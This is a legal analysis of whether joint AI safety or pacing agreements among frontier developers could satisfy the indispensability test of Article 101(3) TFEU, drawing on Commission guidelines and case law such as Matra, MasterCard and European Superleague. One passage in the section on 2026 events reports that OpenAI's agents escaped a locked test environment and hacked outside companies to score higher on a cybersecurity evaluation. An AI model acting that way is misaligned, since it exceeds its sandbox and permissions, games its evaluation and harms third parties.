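# Whether AI developers need joint safety commitments: the indispensability test in EU competition law

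## What Article 101(3) TFEU asks and what AI developers propose to agree

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's rule on agreements between firms. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its third exempts those that meet four conditions, one of which is that the restriction be indispensable to the benefit the firms claim for it. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called on the industry to slow down for the sake of safety. If rivals such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree with each other to hold back their models, they restrict competition in a fairly plain sense. They may still have a defence in EU law if nothing short of an agreement would bring the same gain in safety. (The initials TFEU matter here, because the EU's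 AI Act has an Article 101 of its own, on fines.)

### The prohibition and the exemption

Article 101(1) TFEU covers agreements between "undertakings" (in practice, firms), decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" (coordination that stops short of an agreement). It applies when the conduct is capable of affecting trade between member states and has the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition as its object or effect. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* lists examples, starting with price fixing. The second is agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise among competitors to release models later, or to develop them more slowly, closely resembles this example.

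Wording such a promise softly does not take it outside the rule. According to Oxford University Press' textbook outline *EU competition law*, an "agreement" includes informal arrangements such as a gentleman's agreement, and an association's non-binding recommendation counts as a decision if the members normally comply with it. Competitors have not colluded, however, if they behave alike because of market conditions and there is no evidence that they communicated. So a developer that decides on its own to delay a model (a unilateral commitment) does not have to justify the delay under Article 101 TFEU, but two developers who promise each other the same delay (a joint commitment) very probably do, even if the promise is not binding.

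Most of the companies concerned are American, but the rule can reach any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU, as Hua and Belfield (2021) point out. Their paper, *AI & Antitrust*, examines fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law. An agreement that breaks the rule is void. The Commission, which enforces the rule, can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and private claims for damages can be far larger than the fine.

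Article 101(3) TFEU exempts an agreement from the prohibition in Article 101(1) only if it meets four conditions. First, the agreement must improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote technical or economic progress. Second, consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Third, every restriction in the agreement must be indispensable to obtaining that benefit. Roughly, this means that each restriction must be reasonably necessary and that no realistic alternative would achieve the same benefit with less harm to competition. Fourth, the agreement must not enable the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. A safety pact whose restrictions are indispensable could therefore still fail, for instance because it left customers with no real choice of supplier.

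Firms have to assess for themselves whether their agreements meet the conditions of Article 101(3). Until Regulation 1/2003 began to apply on 1 May 2004, they could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. If an authority or a private claimant now challenges an agreement, the challenger has to prove that it restricts competition, and the firms have to prove that the exemption applies. The Commission can still send informal guidance on a novel question, but its letter does not bind a court. Developers who want to rely on indispensability would thus have to judge in advance, at their own risk, what they and their rivals would do without the agreement, and keep the evidence for that judgment.

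That risk can matter even if nobody ever opens a case. Hua and Belfield observe that legal uncertainty alone could dissuade companies from cooperating. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and security, likewise argues that real and perceived uncertainty about US antitrust law discourages the leading labs from collaborating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

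### The calls to slow down in 2026

For some years this was a question for academics, but it became practical in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman later added that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

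On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that they were asking to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace immediately. An early count he reproduced showed that about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, with nearly 10% at Anthropic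 and under 2% at Google DeepMind. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement.

The first prominent call for an agreement between the companies themselves came from five state legislators in New York, Illinois and California, all sponsors of frontier AI safety laws. On 3 September, they urged the labs to immediately establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) described coordinated pacing as "likely the only" kind of mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe.

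In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that each company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. He also proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments then try to bring in authoritarian ones. By pacing, he means that companies take the time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that companies halt training. He conceded that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, in the form of a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors legally hold certain conversations about safety.

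Altman agreed within a day and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. There was less agreement on the waiver. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the idea itself. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes his complaint that a few powerful labs from one country would be setting the limits for everyone else. A competition authority would recognise this objection, since a standard written by the leading developers can also hold back their competitors.

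Within a week, on 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in the Northern District of California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, but not Meta. They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US counterpart of Article 101(1) TFEU. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that the slowdown would reduce the value that paying subscribers get. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies as the acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The filing contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and the plaintiffs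 do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

These are allegations that a US court will judge under US law, but they are also instructive for Europe. Sincere concern about safety would not by itself take an agreement outside Article 101(1) TFEU. Companies would usually have to argue under Article 101(3) TFEU that the agreement does more good than harm, and they would bear the burden of proof.

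In the United States, the debate has since turned to whether any special protection is needed. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that requires protection. It offered them two positions as a starting point, one of which was that existing antitrust principles are adequate and no exemption is needed.

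Nobody seems to have put the question to the European Commission. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, noted that Amodei addressed the waiver request to the US government and did not mention Europe. In a second article the same day, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) added that the Commission has been unable to grant such a waiver since 2004, when it lost the power to give individual exemptions, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. This safe harbour is in the Horizontal Guidelines, the Commission's 2023 guidance on agreements between competitors. A US waiver would not bind the Commission or a court in Europe, so developers with European customers would still have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3)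 TFEU.

### The argument under test

The case for exempting a safety agreement is rarely set out in full. Assembled from what its supporters have said, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety costs a developer time or sales.
2. A developer that pays this cost alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. So each developer does too little about safety.
4. Neither unilateral policies nor regulation cures this.
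5. A joint commitment would cure it.
6. So the joint commitment is indispensable.

Premise 1 is the least contested. Altman supported a slower pace but wrote that safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring "have significant costs".

The claim that a developer loses ground by paying those costs alone is less certain than the summer's statements suggest. The July signatories assert it and are well placed to know, but it is also their employers' excuse. Hua and Belfield took nearly the opposite view in 2021. They argued that AI companies compete on responsible development and that those that fall short can suffer serious commercial harm, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data showed. If customers pay for safety, the careful developer may gain. In his essay, Amodei still hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer,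 but also warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

If the pressure is real, step 3 describes a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison in the Axios headline. Every developer might prefer that all of them take more care, yet each does better by hurrying, whatever the others do. Much depends on whether the second half of that is true for a given safety measure. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI said it would follow within a day, so premise 4 appears to be false of that measure. It could still be true of a delayed release, where the developer has much more to lose.

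Premise 4 also raises a question of timing. The state legislators come closest to asserting this premise, but they say in the same statement that a pact between the labs should not replace government action. They want a pact because they think AI is likely to move faster than government. An agreement that is indispensable only because legislation is not yet in place may stop being indispensable once it is, and the EU's AI Act already contains binding safety duties for the most capable models.

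The July letter provides little support for Premise 5, because its signatories wanted governments to develop tools for pacing and did not claim that a private agreement would work.

The last step does not follow even if every premise is true. Premises 4 and 5 establish at most that *some* joint commitment is necessary, but Article 101(3) TFEU requires each restriction in the actual agreement to be indispensable. If common tests alone would remove the pressure to cut corners, a ban on release is not indispensable, even if some joint commitment is. "A joint commitment" is too vague to assess for indispensability, and the companies' public statements are not much more specific.

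### A specimen agreement

It helps, then, to have terms to argue about. The following agreement is invented. Four frontier developers promise one another:

- (a) to use common tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons;
- (b) not to release a model until it passes those tests;
- (c) to wait 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one;
- (d) to notify one another of failed tests;
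- (e) to pay a financial penalty for breach.

The individual elements are plausible. Amodei's September essay includes both common standards and limits on speed, and in November Amodei suggested a waiting period of up to 90 days, though for legislation. Terms (a) and (d) involve standard-setting and information exchange, familiar types of cooperation that Hua and Belfield expected to raise no serious concerns if the companies structured them carefully. Terms (b) and (c) come much closer to the treaty's wording on limiting production and technical development.

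Suppose one of the four finishes a model in March and the model fails the biological weapons test. The developer must tell the other three and keep the model off the market while it works on a fix. The others may go on selling any model that has passed, so the delay falls on one company, and its competitors now know it is in difficulty. If the developer sold the model in April anyway, it would incur the penalty. If the repaired model passes in May, the developer may sell it at once. But if that model is also much stronger than its predecessor, the developer may not use it to develop the next model for 90 days, so customers wait longer for what the next model would offer.

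The specimen agreement deliberately leaves some details vague, including what counts as "much stronger" and how large the penalty would be. A real agreement would have to settle both, and either could determine whether a term is reasonably necessary or goes too far. A penalty smaller than the profit from an early release would not deter developers from releasing early, and a very large one might make them reluctant to run thorough tests.

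## What indispensable means in EU competition law

In EU competition law, "indispensable" is a hard standard to meet, but a less demanding one than the everyday meaning of something that nothing else can replace. Article 101(3) TFEU does not define the word, so its meaning has to be found in the case law and in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), which use the provision's former number. The Guidelines explain how the Commission reads the exemption. They do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has since taken a stricter line on one point discussed below.

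### The agreement and each restriction in it

The European Commission applies two tests. The agreement as such must be reasonably necessary to achieve the benefit, and so must each restriction that follows from it. The benefit may be a lower cost or a better product, including a safer one. One of the Commission's examples is a joint venture to make a tyre that does not collapse after a puncture.

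An agreement can pass the first test and partly fail the second. The Commission gives the example of a frozen pizza maker that appoints a wholesaler as its only distributor in one country. The wholesaler has spare room in its lorries, so distribution costs fall by 30%. In return, the pizza maker agrees to keep its distributors in other countries out of the wholesaler's territory. The Commission accepts that those distributors probably have to stop seeking customers there, because the wholesaler would have less reason to advertise the pizzas if other distributors could benefit from its advertising. But it does not accept that they must also turn away customers who approach them first. It treats that second ban as a "hardcore" restriction, which could be indispensable only in exceptional circumstances.

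One excessive clause can be enough to lose the exemption. In Nungesser (258/78), a seed licence case reprinted in Open Casebook's *IP and 101 TFUE*, the Court of Justice held that giving one company absolute protection from competition in its territory manifestly went beyond what was indispensable, and that this alone justified refusing an exemption. The rest of such a contract may survive, since only the offending parts are void if they can be separated from the whole.

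The European Commission considers a restriction indispensable if, without it, the benefit would disappear, shrink significantly or become significantly less likely. The more a restriction limits competition, the stricter the test. The Commission considers hardcore restrictions, which in agreements between competitors include price fixing and limits on output, unlikely to pass, but it does not rule out any type of agreement in advance.

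The parties also cannot prove necessity by showing that one of them would have refused to sign without the restriction. If one of the four developers in the specimen agreement insists on the 90-day wait as a condition of joining, the developers would still have to show that the clause produces more safety than there would be without it. Incentives are relevant to that question, because the Commission accepts that a restriction may be necessary to make the parties concentrate on carrying out the agreement, or to stop one party from exploiting another that has already sunk money into it.

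### Which alternatives the parties must rule out

An agreement fails the first test if there are other "economically practicable and less restrictive means" of achieving the benefit. The alternative must be workable for these firms in the current market, not just technically possible, and must restrict competition less than the agreement does.

The European Commission will intervene only where it is reasonably clear that realistic and attainable alternatives to an agreement exist. The firms must then explain and demonstrate why an alternative that seems realistic and significantly less restrictive would be significantly less effective. They do not have to consider hypothetical or theoretical alternatives, and the Commission says it will not second-guess their business judgment.

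The alternative might be a milder agreement, or each firm might achieve the benefit on its own. The sustainability chapter of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), covers firms that hold back from acting alone because the first to move would lose out. Timing also matters, because a benefit that the firms could obtain by themselves in five years is not the same as one they could have now.

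Two more of the Commission's invented cases show how the comparison works. In one, two manufacturers merge their production technologies in a joint venture and expect costs to fall by a further 5%. They could instead license the technologies to each other and keep producing separately, which would probably restrict competition less. The Commission thinks this would probably not save as much, because the firms would not learn continuously from each other's experience. In the other, a soft drinks producer with 40% of the market binds customers to buy only from it for five years, so that it can predict demand. It could do this with less restriction by offering a rebate to customers who place firm orders in advance.

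The Court of Justice of the European Union made the comparison part of its own reading of the treaty in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023). The case concerned rules that required FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football associations, to approve any new competition between clubs and let them punish clubs and players who took part without approval. To decide whether conduct is indispensable, the Court said, one must compare its impact with that of alternative measures "which might genuinely be envisaged". The Court left that comparison to the Spanish court that had referred the case.

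The Court also held that if the alternatives do not seem less restrictive of competition, a judge may not choose between them and the agreement according to which is more desirable. So critics cannot defeat a safety pact merely by pointing to a wiser policy. This could matter when the alternative is regulation. A statute that made every developer wait 90 days would restrain the same rivalry as a private promise to do so, and it would also bind developers who had promised nothing. However, a legislature does not sell AI models, so it would not have the conflict of interest that the Court stressed in the same judgment when discussing abuse of dominance, which arises when a company decides on what conditions its competitors may enter the market. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint about the leading labs.

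### An alternative that would lose money

The case law is most helpful to developers on whether they could act alone. In 1991 Ford and Volkswagen notified the Commission of a joint venture to build a people carrier at Setúbal in Portugal. Matra, whose Espace had just under half of the people carrier market, complained that two such large companies could each have entered it independently. The Commission exempted the venture anyway, and Matra challenged the decision in court.

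In *Matra Hachette SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the Court of First Instance ruled against Matra. It accepted that Ford and Volkswagen might each have had the technical and financial capacity to enter the market alone, but found that either could have done so "only at a loss". The Commission had put the break-even point at around 110,000 vehicles a year, while the companies' studies predicted individual sales of 80,000 to 90,000. (Ford put the break-even point much higher, at 200,000.) An alternative can therefore be physically possible, and open to very rich companies, without being economically practicable.

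Developers who say that they cannot afford to slow down alone are making a similar argument, but they would need something like the car makers' figures to support it. Showing that a delayed model would never recover its costs is different from showing that it would earn less than it might have, and the Court of First Instance considered only the first situation. The benefit was also different, since the joint venture brought an additional competitor into a concentrated market, while a safety pact would hold products back.

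The judges asked only whether the Commission had made a manifest error in finding the joint venture indispensable. Developers who assess their own agreement have no exemption decision from the Commission, so they could not count on the same deference.

A public benefit does not replace the four conditions for an exemption. The Commission had mentioned that the plant was the largest foreign investment ever made in Portugal and would help a poorer region, but said this would not have been enough if the conditions had not been met. The Court of First Instance concluded that the result would have been the same if the Commission had not considered these benefits.

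### How much proof

Firms must demonstrate an agreement's benefit with "a sufficient degree of probability", not certainty. The Court of Justice stated this rule in *European Superleague*, citing its 2009 GlaxoSmithKline judgment (C-501/06 P). In *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), it had cited the same judgment for the point that an assessment may have to take account of the nature and specific features of the industry, where these are decisive. Both statements concern the benefit rather than indispensability, but the two are hard to separate because comparing an agreement with its alternatives requires some estimate of what each would achieve.

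For all four conditions, the firms need convincing arguments and evidence. If these are strong enough to call for a reply and the other side does not refute them, a court may conclude that the firms have met their burden of proof. Good aims do not lighten this burden. In *European Superleague*, the Court of Justice of the European Union called the aims behind the football rules laudable, if they were the real aims, but still required the associations to show "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains". This is difficult for a safety agreement because its main benefit would be preventing an accident, which is hard to quantify.

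### Ancillary restraints

Competition lawyers also refer to necessity in two tests under Article 101(1) TFEU. An agreement that meets either test falls outside the prohibition, so it does not need an exemption.

A restriction is "ancillary" if it is secondary to a main operation that does not itself restrict competition, if that operation could not go ahead without it, and if it is proportionate. The law then treats the restriction the same way as the main operation. Lawyers call the second condition "objective necessity". It sounds much like indispensability, and MasterCard accused the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) of confusing the two.

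The dispute was about default fees that a shop's bank paid to the cardholder's bank on card payments. The Commission had found that the fees restricted competition between the banks that served shops. MasterCard argued that they were nonetheless necessary to its payment system. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the fees would count as necessary only if the system would be impossible to operate without them. It was not enough that the system would be harder to run or less profitable. This test was stricter than the one in the Commission's 2004 Guidelines, under which a restraint could be ancillary if the main transaction would be "difficult or impossible" without it.

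The Court also explained why the ancillary test differs from indispensability. The ancillary test, under Article 101(1) TFEU, is whether an operation that does not itself harm competition could go ahead without the restriction. Article 101(3) TFEU applies to coordination that does harm competition, and the test is whether that coordination is indispensable to an improvement that consumers share in. A restriction can therefore fail the ancillary test and still be indispensable.

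Suppose three makers of child car seats open a joint crash-test laboratory, which by itself does not restrict competition. They also promise to use no other laboratory for three years, which shuts rival laboratories out of much of the market. Without the promise, the joint laboratory would still open but could afford only a frontal-impact rig. The promise lets it add a side-impact rig, which finds faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. The promise is not ancillary, because the laboratory is possible without it. However, it may well be indispensable to finding those faults, provided that no milder commitment, such as a guaranteed minimum number of tests, would fund the second rig.

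In the *MasterCard* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that if a restriction is not objectively necessary to the wider operation, the parties can claim only the benefits that result specifically from the restriction. The car seat makers therefore could not defend the promise by citing the benefits of the laboratory as a whole, and would have to show what the side-impact rig adds.

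AI developers could perhaps use the ancillary route for a confidentiality rule in a joint testing project. They probably could not use it for a pact whose main purpose is delay, because the delay would itself be the main operation. They might instead cite an example in the European Commission's 2004 Guidelines, in which a supplier forbids all its distributors to sell a dangerous product to certain groups of users. The Commission says that such a ban may fall outside the prohibition if it is objectively necessary for safety or health. But the example concerns restraints between a supplier and its distributors, not an agreement among rivals to sell less.

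### The Wouters cases

The second way an agreement can escape the prohibition is named after the 2002 judgment in *Wouters* (C-309/99). As the Court of Justice of the European Union restated the rule in *European Superleague*, an agreement that limits the parties' freedom may fall outside Article 101(1) TFEU if it pursues a legitimate public aim that is not itself anticompetitive, the means are genuinely necessary to that aim, and any inherent effect on competition goes no further than necessary. The Court has applied this test mainly to the rules of professional and sporting bodies. Its example from sport is the limit on nandrolone in the Olympic anti-doping rules, which restricts athletes but protects their health and the fairness of the contest.

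Protecting the public from dangerous AI looks like an aim of this kind. If the Wouters rule applied, the developers would also have an easier task, because the Court regards the conditions of Article 101(3) TFEU as stricter. But the rule does not cover conduct whose object is to restrict competition, however legitimate the aim. Such conduct is lawful only if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3).

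Much would therefore depend on how a court classified the pact. An agreement to use shared tests for dangerous capabilities would probably not have an anticompetitive object, but a promise to hold back a finished model might. The developers could argue, as the Commission does, that a court should consider the agreement's content, aims and context before classifying it. If that argument failed, they would have to prove indispensability.

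### Three questions the cases leave open for AI safety

These judgments concern cars, card fees and football competitions. None settles how to treat legislation, the most obvious alternative to a private safety pact.

Under the European Commission's wording, a law that has not yet been passed does not seem to count as an alternative to a joint commitment, because an alternative has to be attainable and developers cannot enact statutes. The phrase in *European Superleague*, "genuinely be envisaged", is a little looser. It covers a government bill with majority support, but probably not a law that a senator has only called for in a speech.

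The Commission had supposed that, without the default fees, a rule could stop banks from setting their charges after the customer had paid. In a related objection, MasterCard argued that such a rule would never come about without a regulator. The General Court held that the Commission did not have to show that market forces would lead the banks to adopt the rule, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the finding that the fees were not objectively necessary. This gives only limited support to those who would count a future law, because the issue was objective necessity and the banks could at least have adopted the rule themselves. Competition Bulletin (2014), commenting on the judgment, also notes that a hypothetical scenario must be more plausible when the question is whether an agreement restricts competition at all. How plausible it must be under Article 101(3) TFEU is a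 further question.

A mere proposal probably does not defeat the agreement. The European Commission assesses an agreement on the facts at any given time. An exemption lasts only while the four conditions are met, and a restriction may be indispensable for a limited period, so developers could defend a pact as a stopgap. However, the Commission judges irreversible steps, such as abandoning a research project that nobody could revive, on the facts at the time of implementation. A 90-day wait is not irreversible in that sense.

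It is harder to say whether an agreement is indispensable when a law exists but is weakly enforced, and the Guidelines support both answers. The Commission looks at the actual context and at "business realities", which favours asking what the law achieves in practice. If rivals routinely ignore a safety duty, it is unrealistic to assume that the duty delivers the full benefit. But the Commission also rejects any claim that firms may restrict competition to ensure fair conditions of competition, which it says is the legislator's task. Developers who argued that they needed a pact because others were breaking the law would come very close to making that claim. They would have to base their argument on harm to the public, not unfairness to themselves. They would also have to explain why each of them could not obey the law and report those who did not. How far this applies to the AI Act depends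 on what the Act requires and how the authorities enforce it.

The last question is how much of the benefit an alternative must deliver. Read literally, the *European Superleague* formula could require it to deliver all the gains expected from the agreement. The Commission instead asks whether the alternative would be *significantly* less effective and, in the example of the two manufacturers, whether a licence could "substantially" achieve the benefits. On that approach, the pact would fail the indispensability test if an alternative could achieve nearly all of its benefits.

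That is sensible for production costs but less obviously so for catastrophes. Suppose a pact would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and a law alone would cut it to 0.55%. The law delivers 90% of the benefit, but if the disaster would cost €1 trillion, the missing tenth is still worth an expected €500 million a year. A court could call this shortfall insignificant because it is a small share of the benefit, or significant because it is a large sum. The second answer seems to fit the purpose of the test better, but if the imagined disaster is big enough, every shortfall becomes significant and no alternative to the pact would ever be good enough.

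## First-mover disadvantage in sustainability agreements

Companies that want to pollute less or treat animals better often say that none of them can afford to go first. The European Commission accepts that this can make an agreement between competitors indispensable. AI developers who say they cannot slow down alone need to know how far that acceptance goes and what firms have to prove. There are few decisions on this point. When the Dutch regulator revisited one of them, it found that the market had exceeded the planned standard without the agreement.

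### What a first-mover disadvantage is

A firm has a first-mover disadvantage if it would lose money by adopting a costly improvement before its rivals, but would lose much less, or nothing, if they all adopted it at the same time. When the loss from going first is large enough, every firm waits for the others and none adopts it. An agreement to adopt the improvement together can help by removing the reason to wait.

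Some improvements, however, just cost money. If a bakery fits a €5,000 filter to its chimney and its customers do not care, the bakery is €5,000 poorer whether or not its competitor fits one too. A promise from the competitor would not make the filter cheaper, so the bakery cannot say that it needs that promise.

A firm suffers a first-mover disadvantage when its improved product costs more to make and rivals that do not copy it can undercut its price. Free-riding on investment arises in the opposite case, when rivals do copy. For example, if a firm pays to advertise a new kind of product, rivals that copy the product benefit from the advertising without paying for it. Sharing the advertising bill would help that firm but would do little for one with higher production costs.

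Customers may also reject an improvement because they do not understand what they would gain. Someone who underestimates her electricity bills will buy the cheaper washing machine that uses more power. A manufacturer that stops selling such machines then loses her to a competitor, so customers' ignorance can cause a first-mover disadvantage. Better information might correct this, but it is much less likely to help when most of the benefit goes to other people, as with cleaner air, because a well-informed customer may still prefer to save the money.

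### The arithmetic of going first

Suppose four firms each sell 1,000 units of the same product at €100. Each unit costs €80 to make, so each firm earns €20 per unit and €20,000 in total. An improvement would add €10 to the cost of each unit. One firm, Alder, adopts it for all its units and raises its price to €110 to keep its €20 margin. The other three firms change nothing.

Alder now needs 1,000 customers who will pay €10 extra. It can draw them from its rivals' customers as well as its own, because nobody else offers the improvement. The market has 4,000 customers, so acting alone pays if at least 25% of them are willing, which equals Alder's market share. If 30% are willing, Alder sells 1,200 units and earns €24,000, and going first is an advantage. If only 10% are willing, it sells 400 units and earns €8,000, which is €12,000 less than before.

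If all four firms adopt the improvement and the price everywhere rises to €110, customers can no longer buy the old version. Suppose 5% of them stop buying. Each firm then sells 950 units and earns €19,000. So €11,000 of the €12,000 that Alder would have lost by acting alone came from its rivals' failure to follow. The other €1,000 is like the bakery's filter, and Alder would still lose it even if its rivals promised to adopt the improvement. The firms might accept that smaller loss to protect their reputations or because their owners care about the result. Whether they would then do as much as they had promised is a question for economic models of coordination.

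Alder could also choose a different price. If *m* is its market share, *M* its original margin, *c* the extra cost and *p* the price rise, the share of the market it must sell to to keep the same profit is *m* × *M* ÷ (*M* + *p* − *c*).

| Price rise | New margin | Customers needed | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €10 | 2,000 | 50% |
| €10 | €20 | 1,000 | 25% |
| €20 | €30 | 667 | 17% |

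At the old price, Alder would have to double its sales. A higher price reduces the number of customers it needs, but also the number willing to pay.

These figures depend on two assumptions that firms in a real case would have to defend. One is that customers can switch suppliers freely. If long contracts tied customers to Alder's rivals, Alder would have to keep all its own customers at €110. The other is that Alder sells only the improved version. If it could cheaply sell both versions, it could charge €110 to the 10% who care and €100 to everyone else, and lose almost nothing by going first. The argument for an agreement is therefore strongest when a firm has to apply the improvement to everything it sells, or when the benefit depends on getting rid of the old version.

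Free-riding is a different problem, which the same market can illustrate. Suppose 30% of customers would pay the extra €10, but only after Alder has spent €3,000 on advertising to explain the improvement. Alder would earn €21,000 after advertising costs, so the campaign is worthwhile as long as no other firm sells the improved version. Once the other firms sell it too, and all four have 1,000 customers each again, Alder earns €17,000 and its rivals earn €20,000 each. If Alder expects its rivals to copy the improvement quickly, it will not advertise.

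### The Commission's guidance

In paragraph 561 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission applies the same indispensability test to sustainability agreements as to any other agreement, so a green purpose does not make the test easier to satisfy.

The Commission starts from the principle, in paragraph 562, that each firm should decide for itself how to achieve sustainability benefits. If customers value the benefits, firms that decide well will do better in the market than those that do not. The Commission therefore thinks that agreements are generally not indispensable where there is demand for sustainable products, although they may be if they achieve the goal more cheaply or quickly.

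The European Commission does not say how much demand is enough. If 30% of Alder's market would pay for the improvement, the principle in paragraph 562 clearly applies, and Alder should go ahead on its own. If only 10% would pay, acting alone would not be profitable. The Commission accepts in a footnote to a later passage that an agreement may still be indispensable when customers are willing to pay, for instance to overcome a first-mover disadvantage or to lower costs through larger scale. So a competition authority could not defeat the argument for indispensability just by finding some customers who would pay more.

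Paragraph 563 covers customers who misjudge an improvement. In the Commission's example of oversized packaging, shoppers may think a smaller box contains less, even if the contents are the same. They may also undervalue a future benefit when the price goes up immediately. *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* (Little, Berg and colleagues, 2023) links this to what environmental economists call time discounting, the tendency to give less weight to benefits that come later.

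In paragraph 566, the Commission uses the phrase "first mover disadvantage" only for free-riding on the investment needed to promote a sustainable product and inform consumers. It says an agreement may be necessary "in an initial phase" to avoid this. On a narrow reading, this would not help a firm whose only difficulty is that the better product costs more to make. That reading is probably too narrow, because the Commission gives free-riding only as an example. The paragraph begins with the broader point that market forces may fail to deliver a benefit because of "negative externalities", which are harms to people other than the buyer and seller.

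The clearest support for the broader argument is in the European Commission's discussion of whether consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. In paragraph 582, the Commission says that consumers may be unwilling to pay more for a product made with a green but costly technology, and that an agreement to phase out the polluting technology may then be necessary. In paragraph 586, it gives the example of two out of ten washing machine makers agreeing to give up their more polluting models. The agreement would probably fail, because customers could switch to the other eight makers. The Commission calls this free-riding too, although here the rivals profit by continuing to sell their polluting models. Developers who argue that they cannot bear the cost of safety alone would do better to rely on these two paragraphs than on paragraph 566.

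The example of the ten manufacturers also shows why an agreement of this kind has to cover most of the market. If three of the four firms in Alder's market adopted the improvement and only 10% of customers were willing to pay for it, the other 90% would prefer to buy from the fourth firm, which could take as many of them as it had the capacity to serve. But an agreement that covers nearly the whole market also leaves customers with less choice, which makes it more harmful to competition.

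The fewer customers are willing to pay for an improvement, the more easily firms can show that they need an agreement, but the harder it is for them to show that the agreement leaves customers better off. In Alder's market, an agreement would make 90% of customers pay €10 more for something they had chosen not to buy. The Commission addresses this by counting "collective benefits", which reach a wider group than the customers, provided that the customers largely belong to that group and their own share of the benefits outweighs the harm they suffer. Suppose that all four firms adopt the improvement and the resulting cleaner air is worth €12 to each customer. Hardly any of that benefit comes from a customer's own purchase, so most will not pay €10 for it individually. If everyone pays, each customer is €2 better off.

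The European Commission thinks drivers who buy cleaner fuel will probably pass this test, since they breathe the same air as everybody else. It thinks people who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton probably will not, because the environmental benefit arises where the cotton grows. AI safety seems closer to the fuel case, because the developers' customers would be among the victims if an AI model helped someone cause a pandemic.

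It is less clear whether AI developers could use the sustainability chapter at all. The chapter applies to any cooperation between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective. The Commission understands such objectives broadly, listing human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare as well as the climate, but it does not list AI safety. Whether the chapter applies should not matter much for indispensability, because the test is the same for every agreement. It could matter for collective benefits, which the Commission explains at length only in this chapter.

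### Limits on content and duration

The European Commission also says, in paragraph 567, that a restriction may be indispensable if it brings in enough firms to cover the fixed costs of running a label or standard. But parties that promise to sell only products meeting the standard have to show why creating the standard would not have been enough. It is generally enough to agree on a common minimum and leave each firm free to exceed it.

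Alder and its rivals might be able to agree to adopt the improvement, but they could not also agree to charge €110 for it. The Commission treats an agreement on how to pass the cost of a standard on to customers as a restriction of competition by object. It takes the same view of an agreement between competitors to develop their technology only as far as the law requires, citing its 2021 decision on car emissions. This suggests that common safety tests for AI developers should be a minimum, and that a promise not to exceed them would be very hard to defend.

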